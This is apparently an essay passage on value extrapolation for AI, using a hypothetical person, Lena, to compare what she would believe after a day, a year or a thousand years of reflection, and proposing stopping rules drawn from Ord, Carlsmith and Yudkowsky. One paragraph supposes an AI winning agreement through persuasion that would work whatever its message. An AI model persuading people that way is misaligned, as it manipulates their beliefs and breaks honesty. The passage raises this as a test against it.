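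History gives Ord's view some support, but the progress he describes came from whole societies. New generations replaced old ones, and people with different blind spots criticised one another and had to live with the results of their ideas. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that a single person in a room, or even hundreds of like-minded people, would find the best theory of ethics. The commenter also thinks that slightly different versions of a reflection process could reach very different conclusions, because what people learn first affects how they understand everything they learn later.

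Another exchange in that discussion concerns whether reflection has anything to converge on. The commenter compares reflection to factoring a huge number. Someone who finds the factors 2 and 7, then searches for a century without finding another, may wrongly conclude that there are no more. Another participant replies that a number has the same factors whoever looks for them, while a person's true values may be whatever they reach by a process they endorse. If so, a person can't choose between two such processes by asking which one finds the right values.

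### A day, a year and a thousand years

Suppose Lena eats fish and sees nothing wrong with it. An AI predicts what she would think after reflecting for different lengths of time:

- After a day, she still thinks it is fine, but feels a little uneasy.
- After a year, she thinks it is wrong, because her reasons for not eating dogs also apply to fish.
- After a thousand subjective years, she thinks people should fill the oceans with as many fish as possible, for reasons that the present Lena can't understand.

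The AI should not prefer a view just because it came later, or because the later Lena approves of it.

A better reason is that the later view corrects a mistake the present Lena can recognise. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes several ways a man called Bob could be wrong about what his own morality implies. He may have false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of, or have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. Lena's view after a year seems to pass this test, since she can check for herself whether she treats dogs and fish differently without a good reason.

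But Lena could also remove the inconsistency by deciding that eating dogs is fine. The AI should therefore predict the year many times, with the arguments in different orders and with different people for her to talk to. If she gives up fish in 90 out of 100 predictions, her view after a year has little spread. If the thousand-year predictions divide evenly between filling the oceans, emptying them and not caring about fish at all, none of these is clearly what Lena wants. But agreement between predictions isn't proof, because every prediction starts with Lena and may include the same bias.

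The AI should also check how it gets the present Lena to agree. Carlsmith suggests that persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked whatever the message was. If the AI could just as easily convince her that eating fish is a duty, her agreement means little. This test won't catch every bad argument, since some may mislead through what they claim.

One response to Carlsmith's essay proposes that reflection proceed in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. This is safer than one large jump, but it doesn't limit the total change. Suppose Lena's view can move by one point a year on a 100-point scale, and she accepts each move. If the moves are in random directions, her view will typically shift by about 30 points in a thousand years. If they are all in the same direction, she could cross the whole scale in a century. The process should therefore also require that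 the present Lena be able to follow the whole path, at least after a long education.

A reasonable stopping rule would extend Lena's reflection for as long as three conditions hold:

- The changes mostly correct mistakes that the present Lena could come to recognise.
- Separate predictions agree at least as much as they did before the extension.
- The AI could not have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily.

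Yudkowsky suggested a simpler rule for humanity as a whole. The AI would extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agreed and did not conflict with vetoes from more distant selves. If that failed, it would reorder the steps and try once more before giving up. People may agree only briefly, so before stopping, the AI should also check that the agreement survives some further thought.

The stricter rule may stop deliberation before an important improvement. An American of 1800 might never have accepted every step that led to the acceptance of interracial marriage, even after years of education. Lena's rule would have preserved a prejudice that longer reflection could have removed. A designer who relaxes the rule to allow such progress also makes it easier for a corrupted view to pass.

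For Lena, the rule favours the view she would reach after a year, if the repeated predictions agree. The AI could explain the argument about dogs and fish and let her decide what to eat. It should not fill the oceans with fish because of what she might think in a thousand years. But if many of the distant versions of her objected to letting a species of fish die out, that would be a good reason to keep the species alive while people thought further.
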